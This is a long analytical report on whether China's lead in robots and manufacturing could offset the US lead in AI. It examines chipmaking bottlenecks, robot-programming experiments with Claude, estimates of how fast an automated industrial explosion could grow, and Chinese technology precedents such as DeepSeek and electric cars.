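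Announcements about domestic parts are a poor guide to progress. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) said in November that more than 90 percent of the key components in its new chipmaking machines came from China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But the expert who spoke to The Insider said that SMEE had spent about ten years promising a 28-nanometre machine within six months. A single missing part can also stop a machine from working. Langdao Silex, a start-up that makes EUV light sources, buys 90 percent of its parts in China. Its staff said that foreign restrictions affected the other 10 percent and that Chinese substitutes were less stable, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*.

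EUV is further away. China has a prototype machine, but it has not yet produced any chips, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). A light source from the start-up Langdao Silex produces about 15 watts, a tenth of what ASML's early 3400-series machines had, and even those needed more power for high-volume production. The company expects to take another three to five years to bring the source to market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The source would then still have to be built into a complete machine.

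Memory chips are an even clearer test, because China has plenty of money and factory space for them. CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, earned 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, runs three factories and is building more. Yet *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that no Chinese company can mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips that exchange data quickly with an AI processor.

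The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reports that CXMT plans to begin limited production although only 20 to 30 percent of its high-bandwidth memory chips are usable, compared with about 70 percent at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. CXMT would have to start making 2 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of usable ones. Its chips also performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. Building another factory would increase output but would not fix the faults that ruin most of the chips.

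| What China needs | Main limit in late 2026 | Would more robots help? |
|---|---|---|
| Power, buildings and cooling | Construction time and cost | Yes, but China already builds quickly |
| Immersion DUV machines | Precise parts and testing | Slightly |
| EUV machines | Unfinished technology | Hardly at all for several years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Too many faulty chips | Slightly, because chip factories are already highly automated |

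Robots might eventually help with the research by running more experiments and making precise parts more consistently. But a wafer typically spends two to three months in an advanced chip factory, so engineers often have to wait that long to see the full effect of a change, however many robots they have. Precise parts also require precise machine tools, and Marina Zhang notes that China relies heavily on Japanese and European ones even to make gears for robots.

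### Cheaper goods

Under the output claim, a US company might use better AI to design a better product and still lose to a Chinese company that sells an adequate one for half the price. Marina Zhang compares robots to electric cars, where foreign companies underestimated early Chinese models. She expects China to export cheap automation to developing countries, which would also spread Chinese technical standards.

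The route depends on robots doing ordinary work for less than people cost, and so far they rarely do. According to an index mentioned in Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but they are competitive on cost for only 0.3 percent of them. That share could be higher or lower in China, where both robots and workers cost less.

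The gap between those two percentages also suggests that change could come quickly. If robots became much cheaper or more reliable, companies could use them for many tasks that they can already do in principle. Chinese manufacturers would be well placed to benefit because they have the suppliers and spare factories to meet the demand. Their robots would need AI models good enough for the job, even if those models weren't the best in the world.

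### Drones and other military machines

The war in Ukraine has shown that cheap drones can shape a major conflict. Ukraine made about 2 million of them in 2024, by its government's count, and many had Chinese parts. China makes most of the world's civilian drones, so it has an advantage in a long war.

The Chinese military is also interested in robots. During an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, it displayed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 included four-legged robots, large underwater drones and drones designed to fly alongside fighter jets. These displays don't show whether the machines work in combat or how many the military has. Unitree and five other robot makers pledged in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots, but a buyer could still do so.

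Much of the rest is conjecture. There is no public evidence that any army relies on humanoids in combat. Estimates of how many military drones China could make in a war usually start from its civilian output, but civilian factories would need explosives, radios that resist jamming, and time to change their production lines. The small drones common in Ukraine usually fly a few tens of kilometres at most, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so in a war over Taiwan, China would have to carry them across or use larger, more expensive ones.

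Good software could partly make up for having fewer robots, for example by letting a drone continue its mission after jamming cuts its radio link. The US AI lead would help most if only the best models could write such software. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, the research company Andon Labs tested how well 15 models from US developers could write software that lets a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts and compared the models' software with software its own staff had written with AI help.

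The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched or beat that software on four parts in its best attempts but on only three on average. It could not build an accurate map of the office, and in a real flight it steered the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The tests used slow drones in a single office, so they are weak evidence about combat.

They also found that the models tended to do reliably what models from about six months earlier had managed only in their best attempts. If this continues, many models, including Chinese ones that trail by several months, will soon be able to write basic drone software. Software would then be less of an advantage, and the number of drones would matter more.

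### How the US lead in AI speeds up robotics

AI also helps robotics, and the US has the advantage here. General models provide the vision-language part of a robot foundation model, write the code that connects a robot's sensors and motors, and help design simulated training.

An early example of the last of these is Eureka, a system that researchers at Nvidia and several universities published in 2023. In reinforcement learning, someone has to write a formula that scores the robot's attempts, and a robot trained with a poor formula learns bad habits. Eureka had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the formula as code, trained a virtual robot with it, and gave GPT-4 the results so it could improve the code. After several rounds, Eureka's formulas outperformed those written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks, and the system also taught a virtual hand to spin a pen.

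Anthropic tested how much AI helps people work with a real robot. In August 2025, it randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program they wrote themselves, and finally with no human control. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

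Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed incorrect advice online and abandoned the easiest way to connect until the organisers gave them a hint. But that team was faster at writing a control program and tracking the robot's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it a distraction. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

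The experiment involved two teams and lasted one day, so it gives only a rough idea of the benefit. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed one team more than it would slow most people.

In June 2026, the second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. The model worked alone, except that a researcher connected the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. The table shows the model's average over three trials.

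| | Team without Claude, 2025 | Team with Claude, 2025 | Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five tasks in the comparison | Did not complete all five | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetched the ball by itself | No | No | No |

In 2025 the best Claude model could not even connect to the robot without help. Ilie and colleagues attribute the progress since then to general improvements, because Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills. This supports the view that better general AI leads to better robots, but there is little evidence that better robots lead to better AI.

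Opus 4.7 could position the robot behind the ball and knock it, but it could not correct small errors as the ball rolled. The experiment did not test low-level joint control, because the manufacturer had already taught the robot to walk. Frontier models therefore save a lot of programming time but don't yet replace specialised robot models. Their scores of zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam support the same conclusion.

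The US lead in AI is also hard to turn into better robots because it is a lead in large models that companies keep closed. A robot has to react in a fraction of a second, so developers usually build its model from a small vision-language model rather than a huge frontier one. Alibaba's small open-weight Qwen models are a popular starting point.

### Why Chinese robot makers would share the gains

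Many of these gains would soon reach China. Eureka's method and code are public, so a Chinese company could use them with a Chinese language model. Code that a US model writes can also spread, because it runs without the model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, but a customer elsewhere can publish or sell the code their models write.

Chinese labs also have capable coding models. Qian reports that MiniMax, a leading lab, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. If Chinese models trail by four to eight months, a Chinese robot maker should be able to get programming help like Opus 4.7's within about that time. If the model were open-weight, the company could also run it on its own computers and adapt it to its robots.

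Project Fetch shows how closely the two industries are connected. It used Unitree's Go2 robot, according to Robohorizon's *Anthropic's Claude AI Teaches a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2025). A US model that makes such robots easier to program also makes them more useful to Unitree's customers.

Some advantages would spread more slowly. Google DeepMind and Figure can keep their best robot models and training data private, and US labs can run far more simulation. If labs also keep their strongest general models in-house for longer, US robot makers that work with those labs could gain a lead of more than a few months. The US would benefit most from a breakthrough that was hard to copy and needed a lot of compute.

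### Which claim each route supports

| Route | Claim it supports | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data | The robotics claim, and possibly the better-AI claim | Robot data improves abilities outside robotics |
| More compute | The better-AI claim | Robots relieve the shortage of advanced chips |
| Cheaper production | The output claim | Robots do ordinary work for less than people cost |
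| AI that improves robots | Counts against the robotics claim | US companies keep the gains to themselves |

The claim that better robots would raise China's output has the most support, because it does not require China to catch up in AI models or chips. The claim that they would give China better AI is much weaker, since robot data has not yet improved general models and chip production depends on machines and skills that more labour cannot replace.

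The US lead in AI could still prevent China from taking a clear lead in robotics, especially in software. But if US advances reach Chinese companies within months, that would also strengthen the claim that China's robot output could give it an advantage. A company that gets a good AI model for robots six months after its developer can still overtake that developer if it can build ten times as many robots.

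## How fast an automated industry could grow

Robots already help make other robots, but people still build the factories, repair the machines and mine the metals. If AI and robots could do all of that work, factories could multiply without more workers, and physical production might double every year or so. Some researchers call this an industrial explosion. China would begin with more factories and robots, but the US might begin earlier, and even a short head start matters a lot when production doubles quickly.

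### From directed workers to tiny machines

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. They call the paper a rough note with uncertain methods and conclusions. They expect an industrial explosion to go through three stages.

At first, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. Cameras and microphones let an AI watch each worker and give advice, and the same data helps it reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that output could double because ordinary workers would perform like the best ones, triple because AI would run firms better, and double again because office workers would move into manual jobs. They round this twelvefold gain down to tenfold. But ten times the output would take far more steel, electricity and machinery,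 which the estimate leaves out. China could benefit most from this stage, since it has more than 100 million manufacturing employees and the US has about 13 million.

People can only work so efficiently, so demand would then shift to fully autonomous factories. A network of these factories would make the parts for machines that make other machines, including all the machines in the network, but no single robot would copy itself. Many of the robots might be humanoids at first, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but more specialised designs would gradually replace them.

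The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time. The comparison shows that fast copying is physically possible, but not that engineers could build machines that do it. This stage has little bearing on whether China could make a leap in the next few years.

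Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after AI has begun to speed up its own development. Office and research tasks are easier to automate than physical ones because they are less varied, leave plenty of records to train on and take place on computers. Industrial growth should also be slower than AI progress. AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, but robot technology may take one to four years to double. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, whereas building millions of copies of a perfect robot would take years.

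### Two estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. Both assume today's machines, with cheap and plentiful AI to control them. The first estimate compares what factories and machines are worth with what they produce:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

A factory's value added is the value of its output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturers could replace their existing ones in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6).

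The note mistakenly gives the totals in billions of dollars. Official US accounts value the physical capital of all private industry at about $27 trillion (Binder, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, 2026), so manufacturing's share must also be in trillions. A summary table in the note also inverts the ratio, although the calculation is correct.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, but automated factories could run day and night. The largest adjustment is for better management by AI, which they think could cut the time by a factor of two to four. This brings their estimate to a year or less.

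The division also simplifies growth by assuming that new machines produce nothing until the doubling is complete. If they started work immediately, the same figures would give a doubling time of about 1.4 years before any adjustment. Wear and tear would lengthen that time, since some output has to replace old machines.

The second estimate asks how long a humanoid would take to pay for another one:

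doubling time = cost of a robot ÷ value of its work per year

A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months (100,000 ÷ 240,000 of a year). The summary table inverts this ratio too.

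Five months is too short, mainly because of the cost of factories. A factory's owner spreads its cost over perhaps ten years of production, so each robot's price includes only a small share. If the number of factories had to double in one year, that year's robots would have to cover the whole cost, making this part of the price ten times higher. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive, if it were possible at all. These problems raise the estimate to one or two years. Davidson and Hadshar then halve it, because human thinking may account for half the cost of building a robot and AI would do that work cheaply.

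Both methods give about a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because each relies on a guess that AI would at least double productivity. Without that gain, the first method gives about two years. The note is also inconsistent, giving about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of its appendix.

### A check using the accounts of 400 industries

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses a more thorough method based on the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. For example, they record how much ore and electricity it takes to make aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft.

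*The AI industrial explosion part 1* adds the buildings and machines each industry needs and how quickly they wear out, and it replaces the workers with robots and computers. It then calculates which mix of industries can grow fastest if they all grow at the same rate, using a method the mathematician John von Neumann devised. The calculation includes the mines, power plants and building firms that one for manufacturing alone leaves out.

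| | Factories run as hard as in an emergency | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| Part of output consumed | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

These doubling times allow for construction delays and for mining that needs twice as much equipment as today. They assume no new technology beyond full automation. The cost of robots hardly affects them, because Binder assumes a $30,000 robot does work worth about $260,000 a year, which pays for it in six weeks. Growth is still limited by the supply of steel, electricity and buildings. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder assumes producers can adapt their methods to robots, for instance by putting up cheaper buildings that don't last as long, and his central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

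These rates assume an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. The US economy produces too many services and consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. Changing that mix would take several years, as *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. China's economy already has proportionally more heavy industry, so it should have less to change. Binder found no reliable Chinese data, but he would expect somewhat faster growth there.

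Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth. Binder replies that this amounts to predicting that AI won't automate everything, which he accepts may be right. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but are very little evidence of how likely it is. His reading is fair, because the calculations begin once robots can do nearly every job, which is far beyond what they manage in today's tests.

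### Why growth might speed up

If technology stayed the same, production would double at a constant rate. But costs tend to fall as an industry gains experience, a pattern known as a learning curve. Davidson and Hadshar assume that if robots became twice as easy to make, their number would grow twice as fast. The pace of growth then depends on how many times production has to double before costs halve.

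Evidence from other industries varies widely. The number of doublings is about three for the economy as a whole, 1 to 2.5 for hardware and 2 to 10 for energy. Computer chips are a famous exception at only 0.2. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates one doubling for robots but does not provide its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to five.

Suppose an automated industry takes a year to double in size for the first time. At a constant growth rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would take ten years. If the growth rate itself doubled with every five doublings in size, the ten doublings would take 5.8 years. They would take 4.4 years if the rate doubled with every three doublings in size, and two years if it doubled with each one.

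The assumption matters much less at the start. With the middle value of three, the first two doublings would take 1.8 years instead of 2. So the learning curve would do little to help a country that is behind during the period that decides who leads first. The estimates come from industries that people run, and AI might learn faster, but Davidson and Hadshar accept that if one part of the system improves slowly, such as power plants, it could hold back the rest.

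### The head start that would cancel China's larger base

Suppose that both countries' automated industries double every *d* years and that China's starts *k* times as large. If the US starts *h* years earlier, its industry will have grown by a factor of 2^(h/d) when China starts. The two are then the same size if 2^(h/d) = k. Solving for *h* gives:

h = d × log₂(k)

Here log₂(k) is the number of doublings the US needs to catch up, and each takes *d* years.

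The head start the US would need depends on what counts as the base. If the base is industrial robots, China has about 2 million and the US about 400,000, so *k* is 5. With a doubling time of one year, the US would need a head start of 2.3 years. The ratio is rising, because China's advantage in new installations is even larger.

The ratio is much smaller for manufacturing output. At market exchange rates, Chinese manufacturers add roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times as much value as US ones, depending on the year. If *k* is 1.7, a head start of about nine months is enough.

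Industrial robots are a small part of a country's machinery, so counting them probably exaggerates China's advantage. Manufacturing output probably understates it, because it includes expensive products such as medicines that don't help to build factories. Binder's work suggests that energy and metals matter more. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the US and makes about 12 times as much steel, though much of that steel goes into buildings that an automated industry would not need.

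| Doubling time | Manufacturing output (*k* = 1.7) | Electricity (*k* = 2.3) | Industrial robots (*k* = 5) | Steel (*k* = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.4 years | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 1 year | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 2.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 2 years | 1.5 years | 2.4 years | 4.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 4 years | 3.1 years | 4.8 years | 9.3 years | 14.3 years |

Chinese models trail US ones by roughly four to eight months on public tests. If industry doubled every year, a head start of that length would multiply US production by only 1.3 to 1.6, too little to offset even the smallest ratio in the table. If industry doubled every six months, the same head start would multiply production by 1.6 to 2.5. The faster industry grows, the more a lead in AI matters relative to having more factories.

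A lead in AI models would not necessarily give the US the same head start in industry, or any head start at all, because US companies would also need millions of motors and magnets. These mostly come from China, and replacing Chinese suppliers would take years.

The formula also assumes that both countries' industries grow at the same rate, but small differences add up. If one country's doubling time is *a* years and the other's is *b* years, the faster one gains 1/a − 1/b doublings on the slower one every year. If the US doubled its industry every nine months and China every 12, and both started at the same time, the US would catch up in 2.3 years for *k* = 1.7 and in seven years for *k* = 5.

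China's industry could also grow faster than that of the US, in which case a US head start would only delay China in overtaking it. Suppose Chinese industry doubled every year, US industry doubled every 15 months, and the US started two years earlier. With *k* at 1.7, US industry would be 1.8 times as large as China's when China started, and China would overtake the US about four years later.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

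In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers the more extreme possibility that the country leading in AI could end up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls this speculative.

Ordinary exponential growth does not lead to this. If two economies both grow at 3 percent a year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Davidson's argument requires growth that accelerates as an economy gets bigger, which he thinks automation could bring about, because output could then buy more robot workers, who would produce more output. He illustrates it with this equation:

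Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − cY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is time and *c* is a constant. Under this equation, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Suppose one country starts at 100 and another at 80, and *c* is 0.001, so their initial growth rates are 10 and 8 percent a year. After five years they would reach 200 and 133, and after nine years 1,000 and 286. The larger economy would go from 1.25 times the size of the smaller one to 3.5 times. Its output would become infinite at ten years, so no real economy could follow the equation that far.

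Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need to produce more than half of the world's output before it could outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks this is plausible for the US because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. He says a similar rise could take the US to about 70 percent. The arithmetic works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio between US output and everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. By the same calculation, China would rise from about 17 percent to about 62 percent. Davidson says China could pass half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) required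 a huge industrial build-out. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, so leaving world trade would hurt its economy. Davidson imagines that US output might fall for a time to a third of its previous level if the country cut itself off suddenly, but says this could be worth accepting if the economy then doubled every year. The country could also withdraw gradually or use the threat of leaving to negotiate better terms.

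His strongest objection is that technology spreads, because others can copy what the leader has to invent. After OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, other labs found it much easier to build something similar. Robots would be even harder to keep secret, because a buyer can take one apart. To stop the copying, the US government would have to block many profitable sales by US companies, including sales to friendly democracies.

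Davidson adds that most of the world's workers and factories are outside the US. Getting the full value of US AI would therefore mean using it abroad, for example to tell workers in German factories how to build new robots. Those robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. This argument is stronger for China, which has more factories. Even if the US government kept US models out of China, Chinese models a few months behind might be good enough to direct the work.

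Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop the spread of technology. He thinks this is most likely if the US and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian countries. Such a bloc would include Japan and South Korea, which would give it many of the precision parts and memory chips that China lacks. Its size would also offset much of China's advantage over the US alone.

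### Whether an authoritarian state could win the industrial race

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeCast*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win industrial dominance. In a March episode, the economist Phil Trammell discussed whether autocracies could outgrow democracies.

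The best reason to think China could expand an automated industry faster than the US is that its government can make people consume less, leaving more output to reinvest. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, one that reinvested 80 percent would double every 12.5 months. China already invests about 40 percent of its GDP, roughly twice the US share.

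Suppose the US reaches AGI first and starts automating its economy two years before China. China starts with an industrial base 1.7 times as large and reinvests 80 percent of its output, while the US reinvests 50 percent. When China starts, the US automated economy would be about 1.35 times the size of China's, but China would overtake it 14 or 15 months later.

But the US might not keep consuming half its output. Binder expects countries that control the machines to reinvest most of what they produce, because they would otherwise fall behind. Democracies have also accepted large cuts in consumption during wars. The US and China could therefore save at closer rates if both thought the contest mattered enough.

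An authoritarian government can also clear land and approve power plants without long court cases. It could more easily stop companies from selling technology abroad, which Davidson considers necessary for outgrowing the world. But reinvestment only helps if the money is spent on useful things, and China's planners have warned that the country has too many companies making humanoid robots. A government that fears unrest might also hesitate to replace 100 million factory workers. These examples make a high investment rate a poor predictor of growth, though they don't prove that China would waste more than the US.

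The argument also depends on good AI reaching the country that lost the race to develop it. If Chinese models stay only a few months behind US models, that condition is easy to meet. If the US reached AGI and could keep anything similar out of China for five years, the saving rate would matter far less.

Davidson and MacAskill also discussed the idea that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological progress, enough for military dominance. Countries have recently taken roughly 30 years to double their output. But a larger economy does not always have better technology. China's economy is more than four times as large as Japan's, yet China still imports Japanese screws for its robots and relies on Japanese machine tools.

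### The robot economy in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems become much more capable than people within a few years. The US and China then set up special economic zones with few regulations, where AI designs robots and directs the construction of factories. The robots build more factories and robots, and each government hurries because it fears the other will get ahead.

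Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, defended this view in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He expects that once AGI exists in data centres, its main limit will be a lack of robots and infrastructure, and that the economy will transform rapidly to overcome it. He thinks competition between the US and China will override normal safety concerns.

According to the scenario, a modern car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. Cars can't build car factories, so the comparison gives only a loose idea of how quickly a whole industry could copy itself. The scenario's special zones are more useful to consider, because they are a way round the permits that slow construction in the US. The speed of construction in the zones would still depend on roads, power lines and suppliers outside them, and China has more experience than the US in building such zones.

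### What could slow the growth

Binder points out that mining, a possible limit on growth, accounts for only about 1 percent of output. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* finds that growth would slow only slightly even if copper and nickel mines needed two to three times as much equipment. Oil is the exception, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most reserves. These calculations capture the cost of mining better than the time it takes. New mines often take a decade or more to open under current rules, and a magnet maker cannot replace missing rare earths with more steel. Since China refines most rare earths, shortages would probably hurt the US first.

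Energy is a stronger objection. Binder estimates that an automated economy would take closer to two years than one to double if the country avoided fossil fuels for the sake of the climate. For a country starting with today's mix of industries, his figure of four years for the first doubling of electricity is a better guide than the headline figure. With a doubling time of four years and the electricity ratio of 2.3, the US would need a head start of almost five years.

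Most factories also take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings, which corresponds to about a year of construction, because builders use materials throughout, including just before a factory opens. The assumption is reasonable for a car factory but optimistic for a nuclear power plant or an advanced chip factory. It may also suit China better than other countries, since Tesla set its record there.

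Computing power could be a greater problem for China. Binder assumes that a server with eight Nvidia chips can do the thinking of about 130 workers. On that basis, replacing China's 105 million manufacturing employees would take about 800,000 servers with 6.5 million chips and cost around $340 billion. Replacing the US manufacturing workforce would take about 100,000 servers. The estimate of how much computing a human brain does could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way. At the low end, even China's domestic chips would be enough, but at the high end, a shortage of chips could stop an industrial explosion there. A reader of Binder's post argued that advanced chips would be the main limit everywhere. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but he had not investigated chip production in detail.

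Permits and regulations, particularly for power lines and mines, could delay growth for years. Binder doubts that they could stop it, because a state or country that allowed automated factories would become much richer than its neighbours. His argument works better for countries than for towns. A town that refuses a factory may lose little, and if enough towns refuse, national growth slows even though the country as a whole would have gained.

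Another reader asked who would buy all the products. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output would have to double more than three times to reach that level, but many of those people could not pay unless governments or the owners of the machines shared the proceeds. Governments could also buy weapons almost without limit, in which case demand would not slow growth, but much of the output would go to an arms race.

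Few factories have a good reason to buy humanoids yet, so weak demand already limits the industry's growth. If AI made humanoids reliable, demand could rise quickly. Until then, building more plants to make them would only add to the surplus.

The most direct evidence against fast growth is how slowly the number of robots has grown so far. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Growth has since slowed, and at the 2025 rate the stock of industrial robots would take about eight years to double.

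Binder argues that growth is this slow because factories still need people, so building more of them soon stops being worthwhile. Full automation would remove that limit. Davidson and Hadshar add that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years when demand was high. But the economy already had the mines, power and roads to support those products, whereas an industrial explosion would have to double that infrastructure too.

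The figures for 2023 and 2024 suggest that China's stock of industrial robots doubles in about five years, while the US stock takes well over a decade. Neither is close to the pace of an industrial explosion. If one began, these doubling times should fall sharply, and installations of power plants and machine tools should speed up too. Faster growth in humanoid shipments alone would be much weaker evidence of one, because a small industry can double many times before it affects the economy.

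## Putting a probability on a sudden leap

There are too few comparable cases to calculate the probability of a Chinese leap in robotics from past frequencies. Precedents, rankings and forecasts can still rule out some answers, and splitting the question into steps shows where people disagree. The chance that such a leap offsets the US lead in AI by the end of 2030 is about 0.3 percent with one illustrative set of numbers and 12 percent with another. The largest source of the difference is disagreement about what better robots would change.

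### Four Chinese precedents

| Case | First public signs | When most outsiders noticed | How long the change took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V2 model, May 2024 | January 2025 | About 8 months | Came closer to the US, did not overtake |
| Electric cars | Large subsidies from 2009 | About 2021 to 2023 | 14 to 16 years | Overtook |
| Car batteries | The company CATL started in 2011 | About 2017 | 6 years | Overtook Japan and South Korea |
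| C919 airliner | Programme began in 2008 | From the start | 14 years to first delivery, 6 more than planned | Still far behind Airbus and Boeing |

DeepSeek's V2 model was cheap enough to start a price war among Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek then released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent in a day. Most investors and politicians had not read DeepSeek's technical papers, which would have given them months of warning.

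In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published soon afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the models were close to the expected trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the leading US ones should have cost a quarter to a third as much by the time DeepSeek trained V3. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, which he thought should halve the cost again, so a training cost of about an eighth of theirs would have been normal. Amodei concluded that V3 came close to US models seven to ten months older, and that the real novelty was that a Chinese company had been first to achieve the expected saving. He considered R1 less innovative than V3, because it mostly reproduced OpenAI's o1 at a time when that kind of training was still cheap.

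Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips. A critical reply, Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO*, objected that he gave the age of an older version of Claude than the one he praised for coding. If so, DeepSeek's lag was shorter than he suggested. Even by the critic's account, though, Chinese models had only caught up, so DeepSeek was a surprise but not a sudden leap.

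*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, collects predictions that had underestimated China and complains that hardly anyone had admitted a mistake. It cites the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, who had said that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. Leahy replied that when he said this, two years earlier, only US companies were stoking the race. Other members denied that the predictions had failed. One wrote that the main predictions, that China lacked compute and that its government valued stability, were still true. Another thought that almost nobody had heard of DeepSeek before V3, so a correct forecast would have had to say that an unknown Chinese lab would soon do something great.

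The participants never agreed on what would count as being wrong. People will have the same argument about robotics forecasts unless they say in advance what would change their minds.

Electric cars built up slowly and then spread fast. In 2020 about one in 20 new cars sold in China was electric or a plug-in hybrid, and by 2024 it was nearly half. Many foreign executives did not see how good the Chinese models were until the Shanghai motor show in April 2023. China passed Japan as the largest car exporter that year, although most of those exports still ran on petrol. BYD, the largest Chinese maker, first outsold Tesla in battery-powered cars over a full year in 2025. Chinese battery makers had an easier time, because for several years Beijing in effect reserved its subsidies for cars with Chinese batteries.

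China's C919 airliner had strong government support too, but airliners have to pass years of safety tests, and the C919's engines come from a US-French joint venture. In 2025 the US government suspended exports of those engines for several weeks.

None of these four cases was a sudden leap, but that is only weak evidence that leaps are rare. Even if the chance of a leap were 53 percent each time, four cases would include none about one time in 20. The cases are also not a random sample, since people remember them for being surprising or disappointing.

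The precedents are more useful for showing where China has overtaken others. It did so in products that companies could improve by making millions of them for a large home market, and it took at least six years. Robot bodies and their parts resemble batteries in this way. Robot foundation models are more like DeepSeek's models, which closed most of a gap in months but have not yet moved clearly ahead. The precedents are therefore better evidence for a growing Chinese lead in production than for a sudden lead in ability.

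### What scorecards and patent rankings count

Some organisations combine several indicators into one assessment. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, built its Tech Scorecard to compare "positional advantage" in critical technologies. The scorecard replaces looser comparisons, the first of which covered 12 technologies in 2022, with a standard method that SCSP can repeat. Repeating the method makes it easier to tell whether a new score reflects a change in a country's position or in the assessors' judgment.

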